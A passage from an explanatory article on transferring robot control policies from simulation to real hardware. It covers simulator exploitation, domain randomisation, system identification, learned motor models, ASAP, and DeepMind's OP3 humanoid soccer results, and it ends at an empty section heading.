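Robot training differs from this example in two ways, with opposite effects. Similar policies tend to share the same errors, so choosing among them has less effect. But a training program does not pick from a fixed list. It keeps adjusting the policy to raise the score, and a mistake in the simulated physics can raise the score just as a real improvement can.

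Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the result for policies trained in several simulated worlds with randomly chosen physics. Let J(θ) be the true average return of policy θ over all such worlds, and Ĵ(θ) its average return in the ones used for training. Then:

average of [max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

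In any set of training worlds, the policy that scores highest does at least as well as the truly best policy. Averaged over all possible sets, the truly best policy's score equals its true return, so the top scorer's average is at least that high. Training in more worlds reduces the overstatement. The proof assumes that the real world is one that the random choice could have produced, so it does not cover a mistake that all the simulated worlds share, such as SoccerBot's rigid ball.

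Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies for the Open Ant robot in simulation, varying the training settings but not the physics. They picked ten with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second, including the fastest, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. The exact order is uncertain because the test used one robot and one run per policy, and cables sometimes caught the robot's legs, but the highest simulated score was still a poor guide to which policy to use.

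### Jittering feet and missing falls

Sometimes a policy's whole behaviour depends on a specific simulator error that earns it reward but does not exist on the robot. This is called simulator exploitation. Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated effects, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). Muratore and colleagues warn that behaviour learned this way can damage a robot.

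Lupu and colleagues met a clear case in their early experiments. Some policies rapidly jittered the simulated ant's feet, switching the motors back and forth between extreme commands. In the simulator this pushed the body forward and earned a high reward, but on the physical robot it did not work. The reward itself was reasonable, since it paid only for progress in the right direction. (Flawed rewards cause a related problem even when the physics is correct.)

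The researchers then deliberately sent fast, jerky commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the body slid across the floor. They changed two MuJoCo settings, which control how soft and how springy contacts are, until the sliding stopped. The evidence for the original behaviour is a video and a description, with no figures for how many policies did it or how much reward they gained.

A second case is a learned simulator, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict a robot's next state and replaces a physics engine. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one built for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The audit is a single-author preprint and involved no hardware. The recordings came from a simulator, and Singh built a MuJoCo model of the robot by hand and tested the policies in it.

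The recordings covered 200 seconds of steady trotting on flat ground. None of their 10,000 rows contained a fall, so a network trained on them had no examples of what leads to one. Singh trained new versions of the simulator on these recordings, then trained a policy in each of three versions. At most 0.2% of practice runs in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test runs in the MuJoCo model.

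The learned simulators gave higher scores to worse policies. The three failed policies had returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 there, while a policy trained in the original developers' simulator had a return of only 2.07 but fell in just 10% of its MuJoCo tests. In the main study that followed, policies from the same simulator fell in 37% of runs.

Singh also measured how far the policies' states and commands were from the recorded movements used to train the network. For the failed policies, this distance was 6.6 to 7.9 times that of the developers' own walking policy. For the policy trained in the developers' simulator, it was 1.9 times. Training had led the failed policies into situations where the network was extrapolating beyond its data and failed to predict the falls.

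Walking was clearly possible in the hand-built MuJoCo model, since the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 runs there. This makes it less likely that a fault in the model explains the audit's results. The audit is therefore good evidence that policies trained in a learned simulator can have failures that don't appear in that simulator. It did not use hardware, so it does not measure how often those policies would fall on a real ANYmal.

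The failed simulators had predicted unseen recordings accurately, which supports a general argument by Dann and colleagues. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event that a policy learns to bring about again and again. They argue that developers should judge a simulator by the largest error in expected return that any policy could find:

max over policies π of |V_π(real) − V_π(sim)|

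Singh's later experiments support this. Singh briefly retrained the developers' simulator on data from the MuJoCo model and saved 18 versions of it. All 18 predicted that model's movements more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. The main tests of which accuracy measures predict good policies were inconclusive. In a secondary test, Singh ran the developers' walking policy inside each version. How well it walked there was a better guide to whether that version produced good policies than the eight-step prediction error was.

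## How is the gap between simulator and robot narrowed?

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate or train the policy to tolerate its errors. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) note that accurate simulation is laborious and often impossible, while a policy that tolerates errors may perform worse. Most projects therefore do some of both.

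### Training in many different worlds

Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions, in the hope that the real world falls within that range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using crude simulated pictures with random colours, patterns, lighting and camera positions. It located objects in real webcam pictures to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The network did not control any motors. Tobin and colleagues credit earlier researchers with varying the physics, including a group whose robot learned to pivot a tool in its gripper under random friction and delays.

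Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied 95 physical properties at once for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. If μ is one complete set of values for these properties, and ρ is the distribution from which the program draws them, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E over μ ~ ρ [ E over τ ~ p(τ | π, μ) [ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ] ]

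Here τ is one attempt at the task. The inner average is the policy's average score in a single simulated world, where results still vary by chance between attempts. The outer average is over all the worlds that ρ can produce, whereas ordinary training uses only one μ.

At the start of each four-second attempt, the program drew a new set of simulation parameters, μ. Each link of the arm could weigh from a quarter to four times its normal mass, and the puck's friction could range from 0.1 to 5. Sensor noise and the time between commands changed at every step, with an average extra delay of 1 to 8 milliseconds. Only the critic received μ during training. The policy had a memory, so it could infer the physics from how the arm and puck had responded so far.

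This policy succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm, about as often as in simulation, although the researchers had made little effort to match the simulator to the robot. They then trained more policies with one property held fixed.

| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 89% | 28 |
| Fixed link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
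| Fixed time between commands | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The trials are few, but randomising timing and sensor noise seems to have mattered more than randomising the masses. Memory also helped. A policy without it succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, and one with neither memory nor randomisation failed in all ten. When the researchers attached a bag of potato crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction, the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time.

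Training over too wide a range of simulated conditions makes a policy cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 points if the floor's friction coefficient is at least 0.5, and nothing on a more slippery floor because the robot falls. A slow gait earns 60 points on any floor. If training draws the friction evenly from 0.5 to 1, the fast gait averages 100 points. If it draws evenly from 0.1 to 1, the fast gait averages only 56, so the policy learns the slow one, even if the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8. A policy that can estimate the friction from the robot's movements can avoid some of this loss by changing the gait.

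Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, argue that this caution holds back agile movement in humanoids. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, claim that heavy randomisation has fallen out of use for this reason. They cite earlier work on a two-legged robot as evidence of this effect but do not measure it.

Randomisation can also fail outright. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, Spraggett (2023) trained a 50 cm humanoid to kick and walk in simulation, then retrained the policies with random noise on all sensor readings and all the simulator's parameters, including gravity and friction. The policies still failed to transfer to the real robot, which Spraggett attributes to large differences between the training and test environments.

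Engineers usually choose the ranges by judgement. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed for a robot hand, widens them as the policy improves. *DrEureka* (2024) uses a large language model to propose the ranges and write the reward. Both methods still assume that the ranges include the real robot's values, and a range that doesn't will mislead training.

### Measuring the real world

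System identification is the opposite approach. Engineers measure the real system and adjust the simulator's parameters until it behaves the same way.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, did this for a soccer ball. They dropped the ball and recorded its height over time, then rolled it and recorded how far it travelled. They repeated both tests in the simulator and searched for the parameters that minimised

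error = λ₁ Σ (hᵢ − h′ᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ (dᵢ − d′ᵢ)²

where h and d are the real heights and distances, h′ and d′ are the simulated ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each test. The parameters covered friction, bounciness and how quickly the ball loses speed and spin. The search method, CMA-ES, tries a batch of values, keeps the better ones and draws the next batch around them, so it does not need to know how the simulator works inside.

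The researchers fitted one set of values for hard ground and another for a soccer field. Half of the simulated worlds used one set and half used the other, with some random variation around the values. The researchers also added noise to the observed positions of the ball and goal, with more noise at higher speeds and longer distances. They tested the policy on a Unitree G1, the humanoid that also ran SoccerBot, with 45 shots on each surface.

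| Training | Goals on hard ground | Goals on grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 83% |
| Without ball measurements | 33 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 57% |
| Without position noise | 23 of 45 | 20 of 45 | 48% |

The ball measurements made a large difference on grass, but on hard ground the difference was only six goals, which could be chance. Leaving out the position noise reduced the total number of goals more than leaving out the ball measurements did, so the policy needed both an accurate ball model and some randomisation. This is also evidence against the claim that randomisation has fallen out of use.

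System identification can only adjust parameters that the simulator has. For example, no choice of friction or bounciness will make a rigid ball flatten against a foot. Fitting a robot's own parameters often requires joint torque sensors, which many common robots lack. Values fitted in one simulator may also be wrong in another, because the two compute contacts differently.

### Learning how the motors respond

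Some parts of a robot are too complicated to describe with a few parameters. The motors of ANYmal, the four-legged robot from Singh's audit, drive its joints through springs, and their built-in controllers add delays. An earlier hand-built model of these motors had nearly 100 parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learned the motors' behaviour from recordings.

The researchers first made the real robot move its feet up and down in waves of different sizes and speeds while people pushed it around. They recorded the velocity, torque, and position error of all 12 joints 400 times a second, so less than four minutes of movement gave more than a million examples. The position error is the difference between the commanded angle and the actual one. They then trained a small network to predict a joint's torque from its current position error and velocity and their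 values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. In the simulator, this network converts the policy's target angles into torques for the physics engine.

On recordings left out of its training, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model, which has no delay. On recordings of the robot walking under its trained policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 newton-metres, respectively.

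Hwangbo and colleagues used the same method to train policies with the ideal motor model and with a hand-built model that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, the legs shook violently and neither policy could take a single step without falling. The policy trained with the network walked at an average speed within 2.2% of the commanded speed. Another policy reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than the robot's previous record.

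The researchers also used domain randomisation, training on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and joint positions. This may help explain why the policies kept working for more than three months, during which the robot gained up to 2 kg of equipment and a motor unit with a spring three times as stiff.

A learned motor model needs both torque measurements and recordings that cover the movements the policy will make. When the recordings covered too few speeds, the simulated robot began to oscillate unnaturally. The model also treats each motor separately, which may not work for hydraulic robots whose joints share one pressure supply.

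### A teacher that sees more than the robot can

On rough ground, a robot cannot measure much of what affects its walking, such as how slippery the next stone is. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that a policy limited to the robot's own sensors did not learn to walk over such ground in a reasonable time. They solved this by splitting training into two stages.

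First, a teacher policy was trained by reinforcement learning with privileged information, which is available in the simulator but not on the robot. This included the exact shape of the ground and where the robot touched it, so the teacher learned quickly. A program adjusted the terrain during training to keep it hard enough to be useful but still passable.

The researchers then trained a student policy to copy the teacher using only readings from the joints and from a sensor that measures the body's rotation and acceleration. To make up for the missing information, the student used a history of these readings, which covered two seconds, or 100 observations, according to *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024). From this history, it learned to estimate the hidden state of the surroundings, in the compressed form that the teacher used, and to choose the same actions as the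 teacher. Only the student ran on the robot.

The student can infer a lot about the ground from the history. If a foot catches on a step, for instance, the leg stops moving although the motors are still pushing it forward. The student responded by lifting the foot higher, a reflex that nobody had programmed. The left front foot normally rose 12.9 cm from the ground, but as much as 22.5 cm after getting caught.

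The policy trained only on rigid simulated ground, but it also worked in mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 on mud, while an established hand-designed controller averaged 0.20 on both. These averages leave out the hand-designed controller's falls, so they understate the difference. In an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the learned policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying 10 kg, a load it had never carried in simulation.

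Gao and colleagues group this method with Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021. They describe both as system identification performed while the robot runs. The robot estimates its current conditions from recent experience and adapts to them, so nobody has to measure them beforehand.

A student can infer only what has already affected its sensors. A robot without cameras has to hit a step before it can react, and a sudden push comes without warning. *PA-LOCO* (2024) argues that existing teacher–student methods do not handle disturbances well enough, and proposes a way to make walking robots more resistant to them. Teacher–student training also depends on the teacher's simulated world. If the simulated motors behave differently from the real ones, the student will copy actions that do not work on the robot. Lee and colleagues therefore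 also used realistic motor models and domain randomisation.

### Correcting the simulator with the robot's own mistakes

Gao and colleagues developed ASAP, short for Aligning Simulation and Real Physics, for fast whole-body movements such as jumps and kicks. They filmed people, converted the movements to fit the Unitree G1, and trained a policy in simulation to follow each one. The policies worked on the robot, but not very accurately. The researchers then used recordings of these imperfect attempts to correct the simulator:

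1. They ran the policies on the real robot and recorded every command, along with the robot's position and movement, using motion-capture cameras and the robot's sensors.
2. They placed the simulated robot in a recorded real state and gave it the recorded command. It usually ended up somewhere different from the real robot.
3. They trained a second network to add a small correction to the command. Its reward was higher when the simulated robot's next state was closer to the recorded one, and lower when the correction was large.
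4. They fixed this network in place and trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator.
5. They ran the improved policy on the robot without the correction.

If f is the original simulator, s the robot's state, a the policy's command and Δ(s, a) the correction, the corrected simulator computes the next state as

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction network learns to weaken the leg commands, so the simulated robot fails to jump just as the real one does. Further training teaches the policy to get off the ground despite the weaker legs. The real robot's motors are already weak, so adding the correction there would weaken the legs twice.

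The researchers also tried to skip the extra training by calculating, at each step, the command that would cancel out the correction. This produced larger errors than the original policy, partly because the calculation covered only one step at a time.

ASAP's advantage grew with the length of the replay in tests between two simulators, one of which stood in for the real world. When the researchers replayed commands for a quarter of a second, body parts were about 20 mm out of place both with ASAP and without correction. After a full second, the error was 81 mm without correction, 78 mm after system identification and 38 mm with ASAP. In another test, adding random noise to the commands during further training also improved the policy, but by less than ASAP did, so ASAP's gain came partly from learning the simulator's specific errors.

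The improvements were smaller on the real robot. ASAP reduced the average position error for a kick from 61 to 50 mm (18%). For a basketball player's celebration, which was not in the data used to train the correction, the error fell from 159 to 112 mm (30%). The reductions were 8% and 14% when position was measured relative to the robot's body, which ignores drift across the floor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of up to 52.7% for transfer to the real robot, well above any of these position results. The hardware tests compared ASAP only with the original policy, on these two movements, so the evidence that ASAP beats system identification comes from simulators.

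Collecting the data was the main difficulty. Correcting all 23 joints in use would have required more than 400 recorded movements, but the motors overheated during fast movements and two robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to simulate, using 100 recordings. The method also needs motion-capture cameras, which makes it difficult to use outside a laboratory.

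### Can a simulator be too faithful?

Morgenstein and colleagues argue that a realistic simulator can make learning harder, especially for large robots. They base this on their experience with Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, where several of them work.

Their main argument concerns the random commands that a policy tries during training. A joint's controller works like a spring:

torque = K × (target angle − actual angle)

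In a light robot, random target angles make the feet stutter, which soon develops into small steps. A heavier robot needs a stiffer spring (a larger K) to hold itself up. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that K must grow in proportion to the robot's mass times its height. If a robot becomes c times as large in every direction, its mass grows by a factor of c³ and its height by a factor of c, so K grows by a factor of c⁴. The maximum torque of its motors grows only with their volume, by a factor of c³. The same random change in target angle therefore uses c times as large a share of the available torque.

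For example, if a typical random command takes 40% of a small robot's maximum torque, it would take 120% of the maximum on a robot three times the size. The motors would keep hitting their limits, and the policy would learn little. Engineers can lower K to make learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly to the real robot.

Morgenstein and colleagues also object that once a company has spent months matching one simulator to its robot, switching to another becomes too expensive, even if the other is better for training.

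Their solution uses two simulators. Apollo first learns to walk in a simplified one, Isaac Lab, with a low K and no joint friction, delays or limits on torque and speed. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the robot's next posture and which feet will touch the ground. The engineers then train a new policy in a carefully matched MuJoCo model and reward it for following the predicted movement. Because the new policy doesn't have to copy the first policy's motor commands, it can learn to produce the movement with realistic motors. It then runs on Apollo without further training.

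The torque argument is plausible, but the paper gives little evidence of how much it matters in practice. It reports that the method worked on Apollo, but does not give the number of trials or compare the method with a policy trained only in the matched simulator. It does not show that Apollo would have failed to learn to walk in that simulator.

The evidence for fidelity is stronger because researchers changed the simulator and measured the result on hardware. ANYmal could not take a step without an accurate motor model, and measuring the ball doubled the G1's goals on grass. Both results are consistent with the two-simulator method, which also ends with training in an accurate model. The disagreement is mainly about whether early training needs one too.

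The work on rough terrain suggests that accuracy matters more for some parts of the simulation than for others. Lee and colleagues needed realistic motors, since every command passes through them, but they didn't need to simulate mud or snow, because the policy could detect their effects and respond. Peng and colleagues managed with a simulated arm that matched the real one poorly, but pushing a puck is slow and the arm cannot fall over.

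### The methods compared

| Method | Real data needed | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None, though measurements help to set the ranges | The real world resembles one of the simulated ones | Cautious movement if the ranges are too wide, or failure if an important effect is missing |
| System identification | Short tests of the robot or object | The simulator has a parameter for every important effect | Errors remain that no parameter can correct |
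| Learned motor model | Under four minutes of movement for ANYmal, with torque measurements | The recordings cover the movements the policy will make | Wrong torques in unfamiliar movements |
| Teacher and student | None beyond what the simulator itself needs | Hidden conditions affect the robot's sensors early enough | Late reactions to obstacles and pushes |
| Learned correction (ASAP) | 100 motion-capture recordings for four joints | Changing the commands can reproduce the simulator's errors | Too little data, because collecting it damages robots |
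| Two simulators | Enough to match the second simulator to the robot | Realistic motors can produce the movement learned in the simplified simulator | Not yet measured, but the movement may demand too much of the motors |

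## How did a small humanoid learn to play one-against-one soccer?

The OP3 soccer project combined several of these methods, and its researchers documented the whole process, from the reward to play on a real pitch. Haarnoja and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, published the final version of their paper in *Science Robotics* in April 2024. A companion package, *Data Release for: Learning Agile Soccer Skills* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2024), contains the raw measurements and the code used to produce the published figures. Other researchers can use it to check the calculations, but not to find out whether another robot would do as well.

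The team chose such a small robot partly for practical reasons. Haarnoja explains in Science News' *Reinforcement learning AI might bring humanoid robots to the real world* that larger robots are harder to operate and repair, so a toy-sized one let the team test new versions quickly. The team added 3D-printed bumpers and arms to limit the damage from bad policies, and a vest with markers for the motion-capture cameras. The pitch was 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, with a matching copy in MuJoCo.

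### Why training in matches alone failed

The full reward for a match had eight terms, most of which apply at each of the policy's 40 steps a second.

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Scores a goal | +1,000 |
| Concedes a goal | −1,000 |
| Moves towards the ball | +0.05 per step for each metre per second |
| Moves forward | +0.1 per step for each metre per second |
| Moves towards an opponent less than 1 metre away | Up to −1 per step |
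| Lies on the ground, leaves the pitch or enters the penalty area | −0.5 per step, and no positive rewards |
| Keeps its torso upright | Up to +0.02 per step |
| Puts high forces on its knees | A penalty for each force peak, with a weight of 0.01 |

When Haarnoja and colleagues used the other rewards along with those for goals but left out the penalty for lying on the ground, the agents still rolled to the ball instead of walking. Training did not get them past rolling because rolling already produced goals, and an agent that tried to stand up would have scored fewer for a long time before it scored more.

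The penalty for lying on the ground removed the advantage of rolling. It subtracted 20 points a second and cancelled all positive rewards, so a goal scored from the ground earned nothing. But agents that trained with it from the beginning did not learn to score, walk or even get up. They stood still if they started a match upright and flailed about if they started on the ground.

A likely reason is that an agent on the ground receives the same −0.5 whatever it tries, until it stands up, which it almost never does by accident. An agent that is already upright loses points if it tries to walk and falls, so a beginner does better by standing still. The penalty had replaced one unwanted behaviour with another, and changing the reward was not enough to solve the problem. The researchers instead taught the agent to score and to get up as separate skills before it played any matches.

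### Learning to score and to get up

The agent learned to score in attempts that began with it standing, and with both players and the ball at random places on the pitch. Its opponent ran an untrained policy, fell over almost immediately and stayed down. An attempt ended when the agent fell, left the pitch or entered the penalty area, when the opponent scored, or after 50 seconds. The agent learned to stay upright because it lost any reward it could still have earned if it fell. It could not learn to get up, since a fall ended the attempt, and it had no reason to learn to defend against an opponent that was on the ground.

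To learn to get up, another agent started on the ground and received a target posture, which changed every 1.5 seconds on average. The program drew the targets at random from the paths between key poses that the researchers had copied from the robot's scripted routine. The reward depended on how closely the agent's joint angles and torso tilt matched the target. The agent learned to reach the easy postures near the start of the movement before the harder ones near the end. Once it could reach every target from any starting position, the researchers fixed the target at the final standing pose, which produced a policy that always tries to stand up.

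Learning to get up took 14 hours, which covered 70 days of simulated time, much less than learning to score. Playing the key poses one after another also gets the robot up, but clumsily. The learned version could move between the poses in whatever way worked best.

### From two skills to one player

The researchers then trained a new policy to do both jobs in a match. The robot was equally likely to start each match standing, lying on its front or lying on its back. At first the policy learned mainly by imitating the two skills, a process called distillation, and later only from the match reward.

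To combine imitation with the match reward, the program measures how far the new policy is from the skill it should copy. Both policies output a bell curve for each joint, and the program compares these curves using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two curves are identical and grows as they move apart. For two curves with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, KL = d² / (2σ²). If the new policy's target for the knee is one spread away from the skill's target, the knee adds 0.5 to the total. At two spreads, it adds 2.

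Training then maximises

(1 − λ) J(π) − λ E[KL(π ‖ π_skill)]

Here π is the new policy, J(π) is its expected return in matches, and E is an average over the situations that arise in play. π_skill is the scoring skill when the agent is upright and the getting-up skill otherwise. Each skill has its own weight λ between 0 and 1. The policy is trained only to imitate the skill when λ = 1 and only to maximize its expected return when λ = 0.

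The program sets λ automatically, by adjusting it to make this product as small as possible:

λ × (Q − Q*)

Q is the return the critic currently predicts, and Q* is a threshold the researchers chose. Suppose the threshold is 50. If the critic predicts a return of 30, the bracket is −20, so a larger λ makes the product smaller, and λ rises towards 1. If the prediction improves to 60, the bracket is +10 and λ falls towards 0. The policy therefore copies its teachers while it plays poorly, and the imitation term switches off once the policy plays well enough. The term comes back if performance drops again.

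Permanent imitation would have held the agent back, because the scoring skill was never trained against an opponent that could stand. Haarnoja and colleagues report that the finished policy moved more fluently and reliably than a system that switches between the two skills. The scripted poses may still have influenced how it moved, though. When the researchers plotted the robot's joint angles during matches, they found many ways of walking but little variation in how it got up, which they suggest could be due to the early imitation.

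### Why the opponents came from early in training

During this second stage, the agent played against earlier copies of itself. The program saved a copy at regular intervals and drew each opponent at random from a pool, as Bansal and colleagues had done in simulated sumo. Their pools always included the latest version, but the soccer pool contained only an untrained agent and the first quarter of the saved copies. When the program had saved 40 copies, for example, the pool included only the first 10.

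The opponents therefore kept improving but stayed well behind the agent. Haarnoja and colleagues found that this made training more stable than using all the copies. They point out that a strong opponent can dominate play, so that a learner hardly ever touches the ball and cannot practise with it. The disadvantage is that the agent never trains against an opponent as good as itself, so when two finished agents play each other, each faces a stronger opponent than any it met in training.

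A varied pool of opponents also makes it harder for the critic to estimate a position's value, since the same position is worth less against a strong opponent than against one that falls over. The researchers therefore gave the critic a number identifying the opponent.

To test whether self-play was worth using, the researchers trained other agents against fixed opponents and had them play 100 simulated matches against the self-play agent at several points in training. Agents trained only against the untrained player, or against that player and the scoring skill, lost more often than they won, and the difference grew over time. A third agent, whose training opponents included the finished self-play agent, still did not beat it consistently.

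Training for matches took 68 hours of computing and covered 262 days of simulated time. Including training for the two skills, the player had about two and a half years of simulated practice, which took ten days of computing.

### Preparing the policy for a real robot

The researchers first attached a known load to a motor, sent it a wave-shaped command at different frequencies, and recorded how the joint moved. They then adjusted five parameters of the simulated motor, including its friction, damping and maximum torque, until it moved in the same way. Simulating ANYmal's motors had required a neural network, but a simple model was enough for this robot, even though its real motors regulate voltage and the simulated ones regulate torque.

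Haarnoja and colleagues say the policy transferred from simulation to the robot because the controller inside each motor drives the joint towards its target angle and quickly corrects small errors before they affect the policy. A policy that controlled the motors' electric current directly failed to transfer.

For everything that the motor model missed, they used domain randomisation and random pushes:

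| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the floor | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Constant error in each joint angle | Up to 2.9° either way |
| Misplacement of the motion sensor in the torso | Up to 5 mm and 2° |
| Extra mass attached to the torso | Up to 0.5 kg |
| Delay of the observations | 10 to 50 milliseconds |
| Pushes to the torso | Every 1 to 3 seconds, each lasting 0.05 to 0.15 seconds |

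The extra mass could be as much as a seventh of the robot's weight, and the longest delay lasted for two of the policy's decisions. The program drew new values at the start of each attempt and kept them until the end. The pushes, of 5 to 15 newton-metres (a unit of turning force), struck a random point on the torso.

The list is short because the researchers expected that varying too much would make the policy cautious. Without this preparation, the robots fell every step or two. Their policies could walk in simulation, so the falls are strong evidence that the training measures mattered, though we cannot tell from them how much each one contributed.

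### Forward falls and broken knees

In simulation, the agent often leaned forward as it walked, which made its gait faster. On the real robot, the same lean often ended in a fall. The researchers added a reward for keeping the torso upright, which stays at its maximum up to a tilt of 11.5° and falls to zero at about 23°. This limited the lean but didn't remove it. The finished policy also pushes off from the edge of the foot and lands on its heels, whereas the scripted controller keeps the feet nearly parallel to the floor and the robot's weight above them.

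The other habit was kicking and stepping so hard that the gears in the knees broke. A simulated knee has no gears to break, so nothing in training had discouraged this. The researchers added a penalty for knee torques that peaked above 5 newton-metres. The simulated motors can produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so the penalty targets impacts with the ball and the ground and doesn't apply to ordinary effort.

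Haarnoja and colleagues report that with both terms in place, the robots rarely broke their knee gears and the agent was almost as good at scoring and defending as before. The forward-leaning gait had worked in simulation but often made the real robot fall, which exposed a difference between the two. The broken gears had a different cause. The simulator could calculate the forces that broke them, but the reward did not penalize those forces until the researchers had seen the damage.

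The researchers also restricted how far each joint could move, to make the robot less likely to hit itself. The limits apply to each joint separately, so some combinations of permitted angles still cause a collision. They accepted this because narrower limits would have made the robot less agile.

### Faster than the scripted controllers

The OP3 comes with scripted controllers for walking, turning, kicking and getting up, which play back fixed patterns of movement without correcting them as the robot moves. The researchers tuned the walking and turning patterns on the real robot by trying many combinations of step length, angle and timing. The kick and the getting-up routine had no settings to tune. The researchers then collected ten trials of each behaviour.

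| Skill | Scripted, on the robot | Learned, on the robot | Learned, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 41° per second | 163° per second | 183° per second |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | Not possible | 2.77 m/s | Not given |

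The researchers calculated that the learned policy walked 181% faster than the scripted controller, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. The differences between the robot and its simulated copy were much smaller. The robot turned 11% more slowly and took 28% longer to get up, but walked 13% faster.

The published claim that the robot kicks 34% faster is based on comparing a learned kick after a run-up with a scripted kick from a standing position. The scripted kick ignores where the ball is and cannot follow a run-up. When both kicks started next to the ball, the learned one was 3% slower. The learned policy's advantage is more fairly described as the ability to combine running and kicking.

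The turning speed excludes attempts that ended in a fall. The learned policy fell in 3 of 13 attempts, and the researchers repeated those attempts to get ten successful ones. The scripted controller stayed upright ten times in a row. The learned policy turns four times as fast but was less reliable in this small sample.

DeepMind's project page still gives earlier figures of 156% for walking and 24% for kicking. In the earlier walking test, the researchers recorded the highest speed over any single second, while in the final test they measured the distance covered in five seconds.

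Pulkit Agrawal, a computer scientist at MIT, told Science News that this paper and another on a larger humanoid were "at-par or have pushed beyond manually defined controllers". This is true of the OP3 manufacturer's controllers, but those are simple. The best RoboCup teams use a type of controller that is harder to match. Other researchers had tuned one for a simulated OP3 with unrealistically strong motors, reaching 0.45 metres per second and turning at 115° per second. The learned policy was faster on a real robot, although the two studies measured speed differently.

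### Pivot turns and blocking runs

The fast turn is also the clearest example of a useful movement that nobody designed. The robot pivots on one corner of a foot and turns around in two or three steps. At the measured speeds, half a turn takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 4.4 for the scripted controller. Such a movement would be hard to script because the robot balances on a very small area and must constantly correct itself.

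Like the forward lean, the pivot was a faster movement that training found, and it used the robot's dynamics more aggressively than a cautious engineer would. The researchers had to try both movements on the real robot to find out that the lean failed and the pivot mostly worked. They kept the pivot and added no reward term for or against it.

The agent also learned to defend. In one simulated test, the opponent stood still with the ball. In all ten trials, the agent first walked to a point between the ball and its own goal and only then approached the ball. When the opponent started elsewhere, the agent went straight to the ball. Some RoboCup teams program this blocking tactic by hand, but the agent must have learned it from the penalty for conceding, since no reward term specifies where a defender should stand.

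The agent's footwork also changed with the situation. It took an average of 30 short steps to approach an opponent with the ball and 20 longer steps to reach a loose ball. Short steps make it easier to change direction if the attacker moves, but the test does not establish that the agent used them for this reason.

A similar test on the real pitch placed a motionless opponent halfway between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. With the opponent off to one side, the robot took the direct route in all 14 trials and scored in 13. This is good evidence that the policy responds to the opponent's position. However, a motionless opponent is an easy one, and the tests did not measure how well the robot predicts a moving opponent's actions.

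### Getting up and scoring within ten seconds

The best measure of overall reliability is a test that combines several skills. The robot started face down in its own half, with the ball at the centre of the pitch, 2.5 metres from the goal, and an opponent standing still near a corner. The robot had ten seconds to get up, reach the ball and score. Haarnoja and colleagues ran the test 50 times in simulation and 50 times on the pitch, using the same set of starting positions for both.

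The simulated robot scored in 35 of 50 attempts (70%) and the real one in 29 (58%). The real robot got up and kicked the ball in every attempt, and it first touched the ball after an average of 4.7 seconds, compared with 4.6 in simulation. It therefore scored less often mostly because its aim was worse. Shao and colleagues later found a similar pattern in SoccerBot, whose movement transferred better than its contact with the ball.

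With 50 attempts on each side, the difference of 12 percentage points could be partly due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the real robot scored in eight of ten attempts, but a result from so few attempts is even less certain.

### Limits of the experiment

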